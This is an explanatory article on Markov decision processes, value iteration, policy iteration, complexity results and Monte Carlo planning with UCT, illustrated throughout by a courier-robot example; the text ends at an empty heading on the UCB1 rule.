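# Markov decision processes and partially observable MDPs: planning under uncertainty, and the languages PPDDL and RDDL

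## States, actions, chance and reward: the Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step, with uncertain results, and aims for a large total reward. Mathematicians and operations researchers developed it in the 1950s, and it is now a standard tool in robotics, control theory and artificial intelligence. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot see which state the world is in and has to work from noisy signals. Problems of realistic size have far too many states to list, so planning researchers describe them in special languages. PPDDL (Probabilistic Planning Domain Definition Language) describes actions with chance effects, and RDDL (Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language) gives a rule for how each variable changes. These models and languages are designed for working out what to do next, and they help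 much less with questions about an unchanging world, such as whether several facts about it can all be true together.

### Why a list of moves is not enough

Classical AI planning assumed that every action has one certain result, so an agent could choose all its moves beforehand and carry them out without observing anything. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, call such a sequence a straight-line plan. They point out that it is as good as any plan that reacts to events when the starting state is known and the effects of actions are perfectly predictable.

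A fixed list of actions can fail when the outcome of each action is uncertain. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021), a set of university lecture notes, gives the example of a robot in one corner of a three-by-four grid, with a prize in the opposite corner and a penalty in the square next to the prize. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Without slips, "down, down, right, right, right" reaches the prize. With slips, all five moves go as intended with probability 0.8⁵, or about one time in three, and after the first slip the remaining moves are usually meant for squares the robot is not in. The robot therefore needs an action for every square it might be in. A rule that gives an action for every state is called a policy.

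Richard Bellman had made the same point decades earlier in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), which introduced the subject to mathematicians. The classical approach was to list every possible sequence of decisions, compute the return of each and keep the best. Bellman argued that this demands too much information, because it is enough to know what to do in the current state. Both approaches are workable when each decision has one certain outcome, but the classical approach becomes "virtually impossible" when a decision determines only a distribution of outcomes.

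### The parts of the model

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the definition in its current form. An MDP consists of

- a finite set S of states, where a state is a full description of the world at one moment, as far as the model represents it;
- a finite set A of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
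- rewards r(s, a, s′), a number for each such transition, negative if the transition is a cost;
- a probability distribution over the states in which the process may start.

At each step the agent sees the state and picks an action, chance picks the next state, and the agent collects the reward.

The running example is a courier robot with one parcel to deliver. It begins at Start, where it can take the short route or the long one. The short route usually works, but the robot gets lost one time in five. The long route costs 10 and brings the robot safely to Midway, from which it can try the last stretch as often as it needs to.

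| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | short | Delivered | 0.8 | +50 |
| Start | short | Lost | 0.2 | −100 |
| Start | long | Midway | 1 | −10 |
| Midway | go | Delivered | 0.9 | +50 |
| Midway | go | Midway | 0.1 | 0 |

Delivered and Lost end the episode, and no reward follows them. The robot always knows which of the four states it is in; if it didn't, the problem would be a POMDP. In this example, the endless list "long, go, go, go…" works as well as a policy, because every move either ends the episode or leaves the robot at Midway. If the long route sometimes ended at a second place that called for a different action, no fixed list would work as well as a policy.

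The transition probabilities must cover everything that may happen during a step, including exogenous events, which the agent does not cause. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks use the example of an office robot that fetches mail and coffee, where new mail arrives with probability 0.2 at every step, wherever the robot is. Most MDPs fold exogenous events into the probabilities of each action, which is convenient but hides some modelling decisions. If mail arrives during the same step in which the robot reaches into the mailbox, for example, the modeller has to decide which happens first before assigning a probability to the robot getting the mail.

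### Bellman's machine and Howard's catalogues

The early problems were industrial. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, considered a machine whose chances of making a defective item or breaking down depend on its age. The state records how many items the machine has made since each possible source of trouble was last inspected. The decisions are to carry on, inspect or replace, and the aim is to minimize the expected cost per item.

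Ronald Howard came to the model through work on catalogue mailing decisions for Sears, Roebuck and Company, as he recalls in *Comments on the Origin and Application of Markov Decision Processes* (Howard, 2002). The model had about 50 states and one transition per season, and the reward was the profit from the transition less the cost of the catalogues. The best policy differed from the one Sears had been using. It also differed from the policy with the highest immediate return, because it took into account how each mailing affected the customer's later states. The predicted gain was a few percent, worth several million dollars a year, and results on the full customer list came close to the prediction. Howard's 1960 book, *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*, set out the general method but used artificial examples because the Sears work was confidential.

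Howard's team computed the transition probabilities from the company's mailing system before they looked for a policy, so they were planning with a known model. Reinforcement learning uses the same mathematics but allows the environment and the rewards to be unknown, so the agent has to learn from the rewards it receives. ACM (2025) explained this when it gave Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton the Turing Award for founding the field.

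### The Markov property

The word "Markov" stands for an assumption about what a state contains. Once the present state and action are known, the past adds nothing to the prediction of the next state. For a process in which the actions are already fixed, with Sₜ for the state at step t, this reads

Pr(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Sₜ₋₁, …, S₀) = Pr(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ).

The lecture notes *Markov Decision Problems* trace the idea to physics, where one can predict a mechanical system's motion from its positions and momenta and the forces on it, without knowing how it got there.

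Boutilier and colleagues stress that the Markov property belongs to the model rather than the world. Suppose that every failed "go" drained the courier's battery, so that a second try succeeded less often than the first. "Midway" would then no longer be a Markov state, because the chance of success would depend on how many tries had already failed. The modeller can fix this by splitting Midway into "Midway, no failed tries", "Midway, one failed try" and so on. The same method works for any process whose next step depends on a limited stretch of its past, but it always adds states.

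### Policies, values and objectives

In general, a policy may use the whole history of states and actions, and it may choose actions at random. Grand-Clément notes that histories take space to store, and that a doctor would have trouble explaining to patients that their treatment was chosen at random. The simplest kind of policy gives one fixed action for each state. The courier has two such policies, "short at Start" and "long at Start", each with "go" at Midway.

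The value of a state under a policy π is the expected total reward from that state onward. With a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which reward is multiplied for each step of delay, it is

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | the process starts in s and follows π ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t. For the courier γ is 0.9. The value of Start under "short" is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. Under "long" the robot pays 10 at once, and the delivery reward shrinks with every step it takes to arrive. With probability 0.9 the first "go" succeeds and the total is −10 + 0.9 × 50 = 35. With probability 0.09 the second succeeds, for a total of −10 + 0.81 × 50 = 30.5, and the later cases add little. The average over all of them is about 34.5, so the long route is better. Adding up every possible course of events is hopeless in larger problems, and value iteration finds the optimal value (the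 value under the best policy) without doing so.

Discounting is one of three usual ways to define total reward. It keeps the sum finite when the process never ends, and economists use it because early reward can be invested. For the courier, a better interpretation is that a discount factor γ of 0.9 has the same effect as a 10% chance, at each step, that the process ends, as if the customer might cancel. The choice of γ can determine the best policy. If γ is below 0.625, the courier should take the short route, because the reward for delivery at the end of the long route is discounted too heavily.

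A finite horizon instead sums undiscounted reward over a fixed number of steps. If the courier has one step, "short" is worth 20 and "long" is worth −10, because the robot is penalized for the detour but has no step left to benefit from it. With two steps, "long" is worth −10 + 0.9 × 50 = 35.

The third objective is total reward up to a goal, with no discount and no fixed number of steps. It makes sense only if the sum stays bounded, as it does when the process is certain to end. The courier's process is certain to end because the probability of repeated failure at Midway shrinks to zero, and the long route is then worth −10 + 50 = 40. This objective is the closest of the three to classical planning, where the purpose of a plan is to reach a goal. But a goal state can't express some jobs, such as that of the office robot described by Boutilier and colleagues. They observe that the robot never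 finishes, since another request may follow any delivery, and that it should wait in the coffee room if requests for coffee are frequent.

The word "stationary" has two uses. Dynamics are stationary when the transition probabilities are the same at every step, though the state can still change. A policy is stationary when it gives the same action in a state whatever the step. Stationary dynamics do not guarantee that a stationary policy is best. The courier's probabilities never change, yet under a finite horizon it should take the long route when two steps remain and the short route when one remains. The same happens in a version of the office robot problem where fetching and delivering mail always succeeds and earns a reward of 1 per step afterwards, while delivering coffee earns 3 but succeeds only 30% of the time. With two steps left the robot should fetch mail, but with three it should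 fetch coffee, because it will have two chances to deliver it. Howard proved that some stationary policy is optimal under discounting with no end date, since the remaining horizon is the same at every step.

### States made of variables

The courier's four states fit in a short table, but most problems have too many states for that because each state is a combination of separate facts. A factored model describes the state by a list of variables, and n yes-or-no variables give 2ⁿ states. The courier can be written this way with three variables, *midway*, *delivered* and *lost*, all of which are false in Start. The robot can reach only four of the eight possible combinations.

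A dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) is a diagram and a set of tables that specify how each variable's next value depends on the current variables and the action. For the action "go", the table for *delivered* gives it a 0.9 chance of becoming true if *midway* is true now, and keeps it true if it is already true. The table for *midway* must depend on the new value of *delivered*, so that *midway* stays true only if the delivery failed. If *midway* instead had an independent 0.1 chance of staying true, then 9% of the time the robot would have delivered the parcel and still be at Midway. The diagram shows the dependence of *midway* on *delivered* as an arrow between two variables at the same step.

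The saving is much greater in larger problems. The office robot's state has six variables. Its location and the tidiness of the lab have five possible values each, and the other four are yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. That makes 400 states, so a full transition table for one action has 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries. When the robot only moves from room to room, each variable's next value depends only on its own current value, and the tables need 25 + 25 + 4 × 4 = 66 numbers. A policy under which the robot also delivers coffee on its way needs 118. Boutilier and colleagues credit Dean and Kanazawa (1989) with this use of Bayesian networks.

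Planning languages go further and describe whole classes of objects at once. A general action might be "robot r delivers parcel p", where r and p are object variables. Grounding replaces these variables with the actual objects of one problem. With two robots and three parcels, the single action becomes six, and the fact "p is delivered" becomes three yes-or-no variables. Adding more parcels makes the grounded problem larger but leaves the general description the same length.

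### What the model takes for granted

An MDP assumes that the transition probabilities are known exactly. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) calls this prohibitive in practice, where the probabilities are often estimated from a limited number of samples. In the courier example, the better route can depend on a small change in one probability. If the short route succeeds with probability p, it is worth 150p − 100. At p = 0.8 that is 20, well below the long route's 34.5, but at p = 0.9 it is 35, slightly above. An estimate of p from twenty trial runs would have a standard error of about 0.09, nearly as large as the gap between 0.8 and 0.9. An error in a probability matters most where the outcome cannot be undone. If "go" worked only half the time on the last stretch from Midway, the long route would still be worth about 31, because a failure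 there only delays the robot, whereas a failure on the short route means losing it.

A robust MDP replaces each exact probability with a set of possible ones and looks for the policy that does best in the worst case. If p may lie anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9, the short route is worth 5 in the worst case, and the robot takes the long way. According to *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025), the robust value is a lower bound on the true value, but only if the true probabilities lie inside the set. The standard algorithms still work when the uncertainty in each state is independent of that in the others. Because the worst case can be a poor guide to ordinary conditions, *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes choosing, among the policies that are equally good in the worst case, one that also does as well as possible when the probabilities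 are not the worst possible.

The assumption that dynamics are stationary can fail too, though a change that the modeller foresees does little harm. Finite-horizon models such as those in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allow different probabilities at each step, and the time of day can always be included in the state. Unforeseen change is worse because the policy was computed for the old probabilities. Suppose the short route succeeded 90% of the time when the courier's policy was computed, and roadworks then cut that to 60%. Each trip is now worth −10 on average, but the policy still sends the robot that way. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for testing agents in such conditions. In one of its environments, a frozen lake becomes more slippery, and the experimenter decides whether the agent is told the new slip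 probability, only that something has changed, or nothing. Even an agent that knows the new probability may not have time to compute a new policy.

The last assumption is that one number per step, summed over time, captures everything that matters. Under the courier's rewards, one lost robot counts as much as two deliveries. An owner who would rather keep the two separate needs a model with several objectives. The expected value also does not show the spread of results. A policy worth 20 on average loses 100 one time in five, and risk-averse versions of the MDP exist for people who want to take such losses into account. Some requirements cannot be scored one step at a time. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of mail that must not sit in the mailroom for more than ten minutes, which no reward on the office robot's present state can express. The state would also have to include how long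 the mail has been waiting, which makes the model larger.

Even where a single number is enough to express the reward, small changes in it can overturn the policy. In Gao's grid, every ordinary step has a reward of −0.04, and the best policy is a careful one that mostly avoids the penalty square. If the step reward falls below about −1.63, the robot heads for the nearest exit, and from most squares it does so even when that exit is the penalty square. If the step reward is positive, however small, the robot avoids the prize as well, because reaching it would end the episode.

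## How value iteration finds the best policy

The courier has two policies, so evaluating and comparing both was quick. A problem with 100 states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰ policies, more than 10³⁰, which is too many for any computer to check one by one. Value iteration computes the optimal value of every state instead of comparing policies, and the best action in each state follows from those values.

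### The Bellman optimality equation

The optimal values of neighbouring states depend on each other. The courier pays 10 to reach Midway only because Midway is worth a good deal, and Midway is worth a good deal because the robot can deliver the parcel from there. The Bellman optimality equation turns this into a rule: the optimal value of a state is the most that any action can earn there on average, counting the immediate reward plus the discounted optimal value of the next state. In symbols,

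V\*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′) ].

There is one such equation for every state. Delivered and Lost are worth 0, and the other two equations are

V\*(Midway) = 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 0.9 × V\*(Midway),

V\*(Start) = max{ 20, −10 + 0.9 × V\*(Midway) }.

The equation for Midway contains only one unknown and gives 45 / 0.91 = 49.45. Putting that into the equation for Start gives the larger of 20 and 34.51, so the long route is better, as before. Most problems can't be solved one equation at a time like this, because their states lead back to one another. Ordinary methods for linear equations don't work either, because each equation contains a maximum over actions and we don't know beforehand which action will attain it.

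Once the values are known, the policy is easy to find. A policy is optimal if and only if its action in every state attains the maximum in the Bellman equation, a standard result that Feinberg and He (2020) restate in *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies*.

### Sweep by sweep

Value iteration starts from a guess and uses the Bellman equation to improve it.

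1. Give every state a starting value, usually 0.
2. For each state, work out the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with the current values in place of V\*, and write the result into a new table. One pass through all the states is a sweep.
3. Replace the old table with the new one and sweep again, until the values have almost stopped changing.
4. In each state, choose the action that gave the maximum.

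For the courier the sweeps run as follows.

| Sweep | Midway | Start if "short" | Start if "long" | Value of Start | Best action at Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 20 | −10 | 20 | short |
| 2 | 49.05 | 20 | 30.5 | 30.5 | long |
| 3 | 49.41 | 20 | 34.15 | 34.15 | long |
| 4 | 49.45 | 20 | 34.47 | 34.47 | long |
| limit | 49.45 | 20 | 34.51 | 34.51 | long |

In sweep 1 every next state has the value 0, so the long route seems to bring only a penalty. Sweep 2 uses the value of 45 that sweep 1 found for Midway, and the best choice changes to the long route. If the starting values are 0, the values after n sweeps are the best expected discounted rewards when the robot has n steps left. This is why sweep 1 agrees with the one-step courier of the previous section, and why a reward 30 steps from Start doesn't affect Start's value until sweep 30.

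The order of the updates can speed up value iteration. If the program updates Midway first and uses the new value immediately, Start reaches 30.5 in the first sweep instead of the second. Updating in place still converges in any order, provided that the program keeps updating every state.

### Why the error shrinks

If two tables of values differ by at most d in every state, they differ by at most γd after one sweep. For any given action, the immediate rewards are the same under both tables. The average value of the next state differs by at most d, because an average of differences can't exceed the largest of them, and discounting reduces this bound to γd. Each action's worth therefore differs by at most γd between the tables, so the maximum over actions does too.

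If one of the tables holds the optimal values, a sweep leaves it unchanged because it already satisfies the Bellman equation. Each sweep therefore multiplies the largest error in the other table by at most γ, and after n sweeps the error is at most γⁿ times its starting value. The same argument shows that the equation has only one solution, because if two solutions are a distance d apart, then d ≤ γd, so d must be 0.

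In the courier example, the largest error falls from 49.45 to 14.51, 4.01, 0.36 and 0.03 over the first four sweeps, much faster than the guarantee requires. By the end, each sweep multiplies the error by 0.09 rather than 0.9, because the only remaining source of error is the 0.1 chance that the robot stays at Midway, which is multiplied by the discount of 0.9.

Howard proved in 1960 that no factor smaller than γ holds for every MDP. Feinberg and He give a three-state example in which the changes from sweep to sweep shrink by exactly γ. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step, another gives −1, and the agent can't leave either. But value iteration is usually faster in practice, and Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025) offer an explanation in *Revisiting Value Iteration*. They assume that there is only one optimal policy and that an agent following it ends up in the same group of states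 wherever it starts. They then prove that the spread of the error (the largest error minus the smallest) shrinks by a factor strictly smaller than γ, even as γ approaches 1. They also found the same rapid convergence on a random ten-state problem with γ as high as 0.999.

The courier problem meets the theorem's conditions only if we merge Delivered and Lost into a single "finished" state. The guaranteed improvement is also slight for large problems. The extra factor is the n²-th root of a constant below 1, where n is the number of states, so with a constant of 0.5 and 100 states it is about 0.99993. The theorem proves that value iteration converges faster than the classical rate, but most of the speed that people see in practice remains unexplained.

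### When to stop

A program can't measure its error directly, since it doesn't have the optimal values, but it can see how much the last sweep changed the table. Let δ be the largest change and e the largest error that remains. Before the last sweep the error was at most e + δ, and the sweep multiplied it by γ or less, so

e ≤ γ(e + δ), and therefore e ≤ γδ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the error is at most nine times the largest change in the last sweep. To get the courier's values to within 1, the program sweeps until no value changes by more than 1/9. The largest changes in the first five sweeps are 45, 10.5, 3.65, 0.33 and 0.03, so it stops after the fifth, when the true error is about 0.003.

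That rule bounds the error in the values, but the robot's owner cares about the policy. Feinberg and He test the spread of the changes, which is the largest minus the smallest. Only the spread matters, because adding the same amount to every state's value would not alter any choice between actions. If the spread is no more than ε(1 − γ)/γ, the policy that attains the maxima is within ε of optimal from every state. For the courier, this test gives the same answer as before, because the values of Delivered and Lost never change and the smallest change is always 0.

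One can also bound the number of sweeps beforehand. Let R be the gap between the largest and smallest one-step rewards available, taking the best action in each state. Starting from zero, Feinberg and He's bound comes to

n ≤ ln( R / (ε(1 − γ)) ) / ln(1/γ), rounded up.

The courier has R = 45, from the 45 at Midway and the 0 at the final states, so for ε = 1 the bound is 58 sweeps, but the courier needs five. With γ = 0.99 the bound rises to 837, and the courier needs six. The bound grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so for a patient agent, whose γ is close to 1, it is a poor guide to the number of sweeps needed. Stopping once the values change little between sweeps takes far less computation.

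### Policy iteration and linear programming

Howard's method, policy iteration, starts with any policy, computes its exact value in every state, and then switches each state to whichever action looks best given those values. When no state switches, the policy is optimal. Suppose the courier starts with "short". The values are 20 at Start and 49.45 at Midway, and the long route would earn −10 + 0.9 × 49.45 = 34.51, so the policy switches to it. A second round changes nothing, so the method stops with an exact answer and needs no tolerance.

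Each round of policy iteration takes a lot of computation, however, because finding a policy's exact value means solving a system of linear equations, one per state. By Feinberg and He's count, this takes on the order of m³ operations for m states, whereas a sweep of value iteration takes mk, where k is the number of state-action pairs. With 10,000 states and two actions in each, one round of policy iteration takes about as many operations as 5,000 sweeps. A compromise called modified policy iteration replaces the exact solution with a few sweeps in which the policy stays fixed.

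Solving linear equations is about as hard as multiplying matrices, so it can be done in less than cubic time. OpenAI lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication to 2.25 in October 2026 and then proved that it can go no lower, according to *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theorists. This matters more in theory than in practice. Feinberg and He dismissed the fastest method of 2020, with an exponent of 2.37, as impractical because of the enormous constant in its running time.

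A third approach uses a linear programming solver, which minimizes or maximizes a sum subject to linear inequalities. The solver finds the smallest state values for which each state's value is at least what any action there earns. For the courier, the inequalities are V(Start) ≥ 20, V(Start) ≥ −10 + 0.9 V(Midway) and V(Midway) ≥ 45 + 0.09 V(Midway). The smallest values that satisfy them are again V(Midway) = 49.45 and V(Start) = 34.51.

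### What is easy and what is hard

Linear programming has had polynomial-time algorithms since 1979, so MDPs have them too, for any discount factor. The running time of these algorithms can still grow with the number of digits in the rewards and probabilities. Strongly polynomial algorithms meet a stricter standard. Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*, define them as algorithms whose number of arithmetic operations depends only on how many numbers the input contains, and whose intermediate numbers stay reasonably short.

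Value iteration is not strongly polynomial, as Feinberg and Huang (2013) prove in *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* using an example with three states and one real decision. The agent can take a single reward now or move to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, moving is worth 9. If the single reward is 8.999, value iteration starting from zero prefers it until sweep 88, because until then the discounted rewards it has added up for moving total less than 8.999. If the single reward is 8.999999, the switch takes until sweep 153. Each further 9 adds about 22 sweeps without adding any states or actions, so the number of sweeps can't be bounded in terms of states and actions alone.

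The agent that stops too early in this example loses at most a thousandth of a unit. Feinberg and He showed that if the goal is a policy within a fixed ε of the best, and the discount factor and size of the rewards are also fixed, the number of sweeps does not depend on the digits. If the rewards were estimated from data, the model can't justify more than a nearly optimal policy anyway.

In 2005, Yinyu Ye's *A New Complexity Result on Solving the Markov Decision Problem* gave the first strongly polynomial algorithm for finding an exactly optimal policy with a fixed discount factor. Ye later proved that policy iteration is also strongly polynomial in this setting. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) extends this result to robust MDPs in which each transition probability may be off by a limited amount, as with the courier's uncertain short route.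 The fastest methods now come from *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* by Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026). Their algorithm solves the MDP approximately, uses the approximate values to prove that some action can't belong to any optimal policy, deletes that action and repeats. Checking the actions of a randomly chosen policy in each round reduces the expected number of rounds from roughly the number of actions to roughly the number of states.

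These results depend on a fixed discount factor. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, let it move closer to 1 as the problem grows, and show that Howard's policy iteration can then need exponentially many rounds, even if every action has a certain result and no state has more than two actions. They build an MDP whose successive policies follow the binary numbers in order, 000, 001, 010 and so on, so the method counts through all of them before it stops. The slowdown comes from switching every state at once. George Dantzig's more cautious rule switches only the state with the most to gain, then recomputes the values. Post and Ye (2015), in *The Simplex Method is Strongly Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, had proved that this rule avoids the exponential growth on deterministic MDPs, whatever the discount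 factor.

Until late 2026, it was not known whether a strongly polynomial algorithm could solve MDPs with random transitions for every discount factor. On November 24, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for general linear programming, one of several results surveyed by Kalai (2026) in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*. Since a discounted MDP can be written as a linear program with one inequality per state-action pair, the algorithm also solves MDPs, with the discount factor as part of the input.

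The same release included a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many steps separate the corners of a linear program's feasible region. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, this means the simplex method, which walks from corner to corner, can't be polynomial for all linear programs as long as it visits only exact corners. MDPs avoid this obstacle because their corners correspond to policies, and one can turn any policy into any other by changing one state's action at a time, so the route is never longer than the number of states. The difficulty is choosing the right changes.

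All of these results depend on the number of states, which in a factored model grows exponentially with the number of variables. A courier with 50 parcels, each delivered or not, has 2⁵⁰ states from the parcels alone, about 10¹⁵. At eight bytes per value, the table would fill nine petabytes. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality, and no algorithm avoids it in general. Michael Littman proved in 1997 that finding the best policy for an MDP described by its variables takes time exponential in the length of the description in the worst case.

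### Goals without a discount

If γ is 1, the proof of convergence fails, because multiplying the error by 1 doesn't shrink it. Value iteration still converges to the right values in the courier example, where the undiscounted values at Midway are 45, 49.5, 49.95 and so on, approaching 50. But the bound on the remaining error no longer holds, so small changes no longer justify stopping.

Suppose the last stretch from Midway succeeded only once in 10,000 tries. The probability that the parcel ever arrives would still be 1, since the robot can keep trying. Value iteration on this probability, starting from zero, gives 0.0001 after one sweep. A program that stops when no value changes by more than 0.001 would stop there and report 0.0001.

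Model checkers, which verify that a system meets its requirements, relied on tests of this kind for years. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that, until about a decade earlier, standard value iteration in popular checkers gave only lower bounds and had no sound rule for stopping. Linear programming would have given exact answers but was too slow in practice. Two groups independently fixed the stopping problem by running a second table downwards from an upper bound. The true value always lies between the two tables, so the program can stop when they are close enough. In the example, the upper table stays at 1 while the lower one climbs, and the method is slow but correct, taking about 69,000 sweeps to bring the gap below 0.001.

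The upper table can stay above the true values if the agent can circle forever. For example, if the robot also has a "wait" action that leaves it at Midway, and "go" now delivers with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses the robot, the true chance of delivery is 0.9. But an upper value of 1 at Midway never comes down, because "wait" leads back to Midway, where the upper value is still 1. The standard remedy is to find each set of states in which the agent could circle forever, merge it into one state, and keep only the actions that lead out of it.

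*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) provides the same guarantee in a different way. It tracks both the probability of having reached the goal within n steps and the probability that the outcome is still undecided. After one try at the one-in-10,000 stretch, the robot has succeeded with probability 0.0001 and is undecided with probability 0.9999. All of the decided cases are successes, so the method can bound the share of undecided cases that will eventually succeed. In this simple case, the bounds meet at 1 after a single sweep. Tests on a large set of benchmarks found the method to be a reasonable alternative to the two-table method, which is called interval iteration.

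Both methods are in current use. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) have language models write short lists of rules for controlling a robot. The robot can use a list only after the model checker PRISM has verified it on the current map. PRISM uses interval iteration, and falls back on sound value iteration if the result is inconclusive. In the paper's running example, a rule list reaches one of its objectives with a worst-case probability of 0.793, while the requirement is 0.8, so an error of 0.01 in the computed value could have led PRISM to accept a list that fails the requirement. Verifying an existing list was also 15 to 103 times faster than computing a new policy for each map.

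### Avoiding the full table

A robot that starts at a known place may never visit most of the states in its model, so heuristic search tries to avoid computing values for them. Real-time dynamic programming (RTDP), which Andrew Barto, Steven Bradtke and Satinder Singh published in 1995, begins with an optimistic guess for every state, one that is never below the true value. It then simulates trips from the start state. At each state, it applies the Bellman equation to that state alone, takes the action that currently looks best, and draws the next state at random. The trips don't take an action while its optimistic value is below another action's, so they can skip states reached only through such actions.

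Suppose that losing the courier brought a penalty of 100 but did not end the episode, and the courier then wandered through a district of a million streets from which it might still deliver the parcel. No state can be worth more than 50, the reward for delivery, so 50 is an optimistic initial estimate for every state. The short route is then worth at most 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × (−100 + 0.9 × 50) = 29. The estimate for the long route starts at −10 + 0.9 × 50 = 35 and settles at 34.51, always above 29. RTDP therefore finds the best policy without visiting any street in the district, whereas value iteration would update all million in every sweep.

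LAO\*, from Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein in 2001, makes the same saving without random trips. It builds the graph of states outwards from the start, expanding only states that the best policy so far could reach. After each expansion it revises the values of the states that lead to the new ones, which may change the best policy. The search ends when that policy no longer leads to any unexpanded state and the values have converged. LAO\* is named after AO\*, an older search method that could not handle policies that return to an earlier state, as the courier does whenever "go" fails.

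RTDP has no clear stopping point by itself, but the two tables of interval iteration provide one. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes a combination of the two methods that updates only the states a heuristic selects and stops when the upper and lower bounds at the start state are close enough. How much work this saves depends on the initial guess of the values. If the guess is 50 everywhere and the true values are near 5, the search must visit many states before it can rule anything out. If the optimal policy passes through most of the state space, the search can skip few states.

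Decision diagrams instead reduce the size of the table. SPUDD, which Jesse Hoey, Robert St-Aubin, Alan Hu and Craig Boutilier introduced in 1999, runs ordinary value iteration but stores the values as a chain of tests on the variables, merging all the states that have the same value. The courier's diagram tests whether the parcel is delivered, then whether the robot is lost, and gives 0 if either is true. Otherwise it tests whether the robot is at Midway, and gives 49.45 if so and 34.51 if not. These three tests replace a table of eight rows. If the model also recorded which of 20 shops along the way were open, the table would grow to over eight million rows, but the diagram would stay the same because the shops don't affect the value. SPUDD computes each sweep on whole diagrams, with the tables of the dynamic Bayesian network also stored as diagrams. Its developers used it to solve problems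 with up to 63 million states.

The compression depends on many states sharing a value. Suppose the courier carries 20 parcels worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Every combination of undelivered parcels then has a different total, and the diagram needs about a million endings, as many as the table has rows. A later version of SPUDD also merges values that are close but not equal, which loses some accuracy. When that still leaves too much to store, planners usually estimate only the values they need by sampling, as UCT does.

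## How UCT chooses an action by simulation

UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees) chooses only the next action, such as a robot's first move from Start. It simulates many possible futures from the current state, averages their results and recommends an action. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced it in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006) for problems with too many states to list. It is the best-known form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a family of methods that build a tree of possible futures from random simulations.

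### What UCT needs and what it returns

UCT needs only a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a next state and a reward, drawn with the right probabilities. It doesn't need the probabilities themselves. A simulator is often easy to write even when a full transition table would be too large to write out. The courier problem with 50 parcels has about 10¹⁵ states, but a program can simulate one step by drawing a next value for each variable from the tables of a dynamic Bayesian network.

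UCT returns one action for the current state. The robot carries it out, sees where it has ended up, and runs UCT again from there. This is called online planning. Unlike value iteration, which does all its planning beforehand, UCT has to plan again at every step, but it can stop at any time and return the action that looks best so far.

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999) had earlier described a method that also needs only a simulator. It samples every action a fixed number of times, does the same from each state it reaches, and continues to a fixed depth. They proved that the size of tree needed to choose a nearly optimal action does not depend on the number of states, but the tree is still enormous. With two actions and ten samples of each, every state has 20 sampled successors, so the tree has about 10¹³ nodes at depth ten. Kocsis and Szepesvári wanted to spend fewer samples on bad actions.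 If a planner can rule out half the actions at each of ten levels, it does about a thousandth of the work.

### One simulation, step by step

UCT stores a tree with the current state at its root. For each state s in the tree and each action a, it keeps n(s, a), the number of simulations that took a in s, and Q(s, a), their average return. Each simulation has four steps.

1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, UCT picks an action by a rule called UCB1, asks the simulator for the next state, and repeats this for as long as it stays inside the tree.
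2. *Expansion.* UCT adds the first state that is not yet in the tree.
3. *Rollout.* From the new state, the simulation continues with random actions until the episode ends or reaches a depth limit.
4. *Update.* For every action it took inside the tree, UCT computes R, the discounted reward from that point on. It adds 1 to n(s, a) and then moves the average towards R by changing Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) + (R − Q(s, a)) / n(s, a).

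Suppose a courier simulation takes the long route. The simulator outputs Midway and a reward of −10, and UCT adds Midway to the tree. In the rollout, the first "go" delivers the parcel and earns a reward of 50, so the return at Start is −10 + 0.9 × 50 = 35.

Random rollouts can make early estimates inaccurate. If Midway also had a "give up" action that ended the episode with no reward, half of the random moves there would be "give up". The long route would then seem to be worth about 11 at first, less than the short route's 20, although its real value would still be 34.5. The estimate improves once Midway is in the tree, because UCB1 then chooses the actions there. Kocsis and Szepesvári allow any estimate in place of the rollout, and a good one saves many simulations.

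### The UCB1 rule

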